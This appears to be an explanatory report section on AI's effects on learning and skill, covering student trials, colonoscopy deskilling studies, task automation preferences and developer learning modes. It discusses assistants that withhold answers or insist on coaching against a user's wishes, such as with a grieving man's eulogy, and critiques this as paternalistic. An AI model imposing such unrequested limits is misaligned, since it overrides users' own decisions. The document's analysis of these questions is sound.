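In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States had 35 minutes to read about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. About half, chosen at random, were allowed to use ordinary ChatGPT, and about 70 percent of those did. On a test without AI straight afterwards, students with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later their lead was 3.9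 points, which is just small enough that it could be due to chance. Students with access also enjoyed the task more.

Cheating may explain part of the immediate lead, since the students with access to ChatGPT broke the test rules more often, but nobody broke them a week later. Most of those who used ChatGPT had it explain things. About 9 percent, perhaps half a dozen people, had it do the work for them. Their essays got by far the highest ratings on the day, but when everyone wrote without AI a week later, they did no better than students who had never had access.

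Contractor and Reyes also averaged 14 other experiments and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations from AI. They note that structured programmes of human tutoring produce gains of about 0.29. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI and human tutors directly in a two-month trial in the summer of 2026. It found equivalent gains on the GRE, an admissions exam for American graduate schools, counting any difference of less than a quarter of a standard deviation as equivalent. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), pupils in Britain also wrote better science answers after revising with an AI tutor, but the tutor's maker paid for the trial, some pupils dropped out, and the follow-up was short.

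*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, with 7,200 students in 55 classes. The researchers helped lecturers in subjects such as statistics and data analysis build AI tools for their own courses, and randomly chose which classes would get them a term earlier. Some lecturers built tutors that answered questions with questions, and others made practice exams or simulated clients for students to interview. On supervised exams without AI, students in the classes with these tools scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than expected from earlier years and from the other classes, with a wide margin of error (0.06 to 0.59). It isn't possible to tell from the trial which tools helped. The students did not take part more actively or rate their courses higher.

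These gains may not carry over to a student alone at home with a chatbot. The Middlebury students had a fixed 35 minutes, and most used all of it whether or not they had AI. At home, they could have copied the chatbot's answer and stopped working. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions of answers on a commercial mathematics website from the almost three years after ChatGPT appeared. It compared problems that AI could solve more and less easily, and supervised with unsupervised students, and estimated that AI led students to spend less time on problems and learn less from them. Contractor and Reyes likewise warn that their result does not mean AI will raise learning overall.

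### Doctors who already had the skill

Relying on AI may keep a student from learning a skill, and it could also cause the translator to lose one she has had for thirty years. Most of the evidence on this second effect, called deskilling, comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI program can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks.

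Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, some before their clinics introduced it and some afterwards, when the doctors were using it with other patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the share of examinations in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Sánchez treats the drop as a reason for further research and not as proof that AI weakened the doctors' skills, because a comparison of two periods cannot separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed between them. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London raised the same doubt in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

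A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| Found a growth of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
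|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their figure remained higher afterwards, but they were then seeing older patients with more symptoms, and the difference disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for this. The experienced doctors' figure hardly changed, but the trial can't rule out a fall to roughly 23 percent, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one.

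Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still relying on it for others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. If doctors become less watchful because they are used to the AI's marks, they may recover once they stop using it. That would be good news for doctors whose AI is withdrawn, but most doctors will keep theirs, and they may only notice that they have become less watchful when the AI fails.

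Limited evidence also suggests that AI can build professional skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better later, though the study compared only six people. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which senior patent lawyers wrote better on their own after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. Professional Go players have improved since they began studying with programs, and chess players have long used engines as training partners. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) describes a 968-person trial in which AI-guided practice made people better at responding with empathy.

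Fan argues that nobody has yet shown or ruled out a loss of skill across whole populations. AI companies' records show which tasks people do with AI, but not what they could do without it.

### Which tasks people want to hand over

Even a harmless assistant could make work less worthwhile by taking over the tasks people like. Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, asked 202 American workers about 171 tasks they knew well. The workers rated five statements based on Graeber's theory, such as "The task feels pointless", and said how much they would want an AI to do the task for them.

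The more pointless workers found a task, the more they wanted AI to do it. An increase of one standard deviation in pointlessness was associated with a 0.39-point increase in desire for automation on a five-point scale. Workers also thought AI would need less of their help with such tasks. One nurse found ordering and interpreting a patient's tests highly purposeful, but recording vital signs less meaningful. An occupation is therefore too broad a unit for deciding what to automate, since the same nurse might welcome AI for recording vital signs and resent it for interpreting tests.

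Tasks that feel pointless can still matter, though. Preparing, drafting and reviewing legal documents scored high for pointlessness, but the translator's defendant would be in trouble if nobody did it. Ghia and colleagues accept that such work may matter, and would have AI do it reliably instead of abolishing it.

AI may be better suited to the tasks people enjoy. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same workers and tasks to compare how people felt about tasks with how exposed those tasks were to AI, meaning how plausibly AI could do them or greatly speed them up. Workers associated the more exposed tasks with creativity, novelty, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed ones with personal contact and relationships.

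This result is less certain than the one about pointless tasks, because Ranjit and colleagues estimated exposure from patents and used language models to simulate workers' ratings for about ten thousand further tasks. If it is right, employers who automate whatever AI does well will often automate work their staff would rather keep. In Gans's model, developers can have a financial reason to prefer automating such work.

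### What developers have done

In January 2026, Anthropic released a constitution that describes how its model Claude should behave. Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to avoid encouraging reliance that is not in their interest. It considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve.

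OpenAI's Model Spec also gives users' autonomy great weight. Its October 2025 update on dependence focused more on loneliness than on skill, asking the assistant to support people's ties with others instead of encouraging emotional reliance. The Model Spec largely leaves decisions about tutoring to the business or school that sets up the assistant. In one example, a mathematics tutor is instructed to give hints before answers.

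AI companies have built modes for people who want to learn. In 2025, Anthropic introduced a learning mode for universities, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, and Google added Guided Learning to Gemini. These modes use questions to guide students through a problem instead of starting with the solution. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a setting that leaves some of the code for the user to write.

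This design resembles GPT Tutor, so the Turkish trial is some evidence in its favour. But the students in that trial could not switch their tutor to giving answers, whereas a student tired of questions can turn off study mode. The companies have published much less about how many people use these modes, or what they learn, than about what their models can do. FutureEd cites Anthropic's report that many college students appear to use AI to get answers. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review by a company that sells such tools, concludes that general chatbots without teaching safeguards can harm critical thinking.

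Building a good coach also takes more than telling a chatbot to hold back answers. One lecturer in the trial by Li and colleagues changed the instructions several times, but the chatbot still gave away the answers to the discussion questions. Developers may also misjudge what people want from an assistant. The 197 developers surveyed by Ranjit and colleagues favoured polite, strict and imaginative systems, while the workers preferred straightforward, tolerant and practical ones. A strict coach could easily become the kind of assistant that workers said they did not want.

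### One request and three responses

Suppose a man has to speak at his mother's funeral on Friday. On Wednesday night he asks an AI assistant for a five-minute eulogy and tells it her name, her age, that she taught piano, and that she was funny.

The assistant could write the speech in less than a minute. It would probably be better organised than anything he could manage that week, and he could go to bed. But the assistant would have only four facts to work from, so much of the speech would fit any funny piano teacher. He might feel that the speech isn't really his, as people did after copying an AI's text at work. His relatives might also feel let down if they found out, since people value sympathy less when they suspect that AI helped to write it. He would also miss an evening of remembering her, which may have mattered more to him than the speech.

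The assistant could coach him instead, by asking what she said when a pupil hadn't practised, or what the house sounded like on a Saturday. He would probably end up with a speech that only he could give. But the speech might be clumsier and take most of the evening to write, and he may have asked for a finished text because he could not face those questions. If the assistant insisted on them, it would be making a decision about his grief that he hadn't asked it to make.

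The assistant could also ask whether he wants a draft now or help with writing his own. Answering takes him a few seconds and leaves the decision with him. But he may not know what he wants on Wednesday and regret his answer on Friday. If the assistant asked about every email, he would soon stop reading the question, so it would have to ask only when the answer is unclear and matters. As a compromise, the assistant could write the draft but leave gaps for a story that he has to supply. That gets him started without deciding for him how much of the evening to spend on it.

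How an assistant should help a woman learning to code depends on what the code is for. If she asks it to finish a course exercise, doing so saves her a few minutes but removes the whole benefit, because the exercise exists only to teach her. Coaching her would take those few extra minutes, which is a small loss if Shen and Tamkin's figures are typical. Asking which she prefers may not help much, because at midnight before a deadline she will choose the answer. If she is fixing her employer's payment system while customers wait, speed matters more than learning, and offering only a hint would be absurd.

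The assistant often can't tell from the wording of a request which of these situations it is in. "Fix this function" could come from either. People can help by saying what they are trying to learn, and developers can let them say it once instead of every time.

### Is it paternalistic to hold back?

Adults delegate all the time, and a translator doesn't feel diminished when an accountant does her taxes. A plumber who insisted that customers try each repair themselves first would lose customers. People exercise agency when they choose what not to learn, since nobody has time to be good at everything. An assistant that withholds an answer for the user's own good overrides that choice. In terms of self-determination theory, it sacrifices the user's autonomy for the sake of their competence.

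The usual reply is that people misjudge what AI does to their learning. At Middlebury, students who had worked without ChatGPT guessed that it would have raised their scores on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, but the actual gain was 3.9 points. Students who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0 points, so people may judge more accurately after trying it. Even when people misjudge the effect, an assistant could tell them that those who ask for the answer tend to remember less, then give the answer if they still want it.

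Liu and colleagues make a stronger case for designing assistants differently. They compare an assistant with a mentor, who notices that a student has brought the tenth problem of the same sort and suggests that he try it himself. They doubt that optional features will be enough, because the quick answer is always there to tempt users. Shen and Tamkin's early test runs support this. In those runs, 35 percent of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway. After a sterner warning, around a quarter still did.

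Unlike most mentors, however, an AI assistant may not have been asked to teach. The objection is therefore weaker in schools, where parents and the public expect teachers to make children practise even when a child would rather skip her homework. A school can choose a tutor that gives hints, like GPT Tutor in the Turkish trial, and can supervise the exam. Few people would accept a software company having the same authority over adults.

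At work, the employer often decides how an AI assistant is set up. A company that pays for a report usually wants it today, and would have little patience with an assistant that taught its staff first. The employee bears much of the later harm, because she becomes less attractive to other employers if her skill fades. The firm has some reason to maintain her skill, since it may need people who can find a machine's mistakes, but it may also expect her to leave and take with her any skill it has paid to maintain. Developers sell to the firm, so a workplace assistant will probably favour speed unless employees have a say in its setup.

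Giving the full solution to anyone who types a question is also a developer's decision, and it steers people who have no strong preference. A default that people can change in one step interferes with them far less than a refusal. Developers could base the default on what most users in that situation say they want when asked a month later.

### What trials can't settle

The trials support the claim that people who have AI do a task for them learn less from it than people who use AI to understand it. Much of this evidence comes from experiments that assigned people to different versions of the same tool. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered learners towards working with the AI instead of letting it do the work, and in four of them the learners then did better on tests. Whether professionals lose old skills is much less certain, because studies of doctors have produced conflicting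 results and hardly anyone has studied other occupations over several years.

No trial can show whether a particular skill is worth keeping. Anthropic gives a practical reason to keep coding skills in its account of Shen and Tamkin's study, which came from its own research programme. It argues that people need to understand code to catch errors and oversee AI. That could stop being true. People could still help chess engines for some years after the engines became stronger than they were, but then mostly could not. If the same happens in programming, programmers who learned to check AI's work would need another reason to value that skill.

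Some people already have a reason to keep up a skill, because they like having it. The translator might decide to translate one ruling a week herself before looking at the machine's version. Judging by what helped students and programmers, that would probably improve her skill more than correcting drafts all week. But her client would have to pay for several more hours, and the defendant would wait longer for no benefit. If the client refuses, she could do it on her own time, as she does with the poems.
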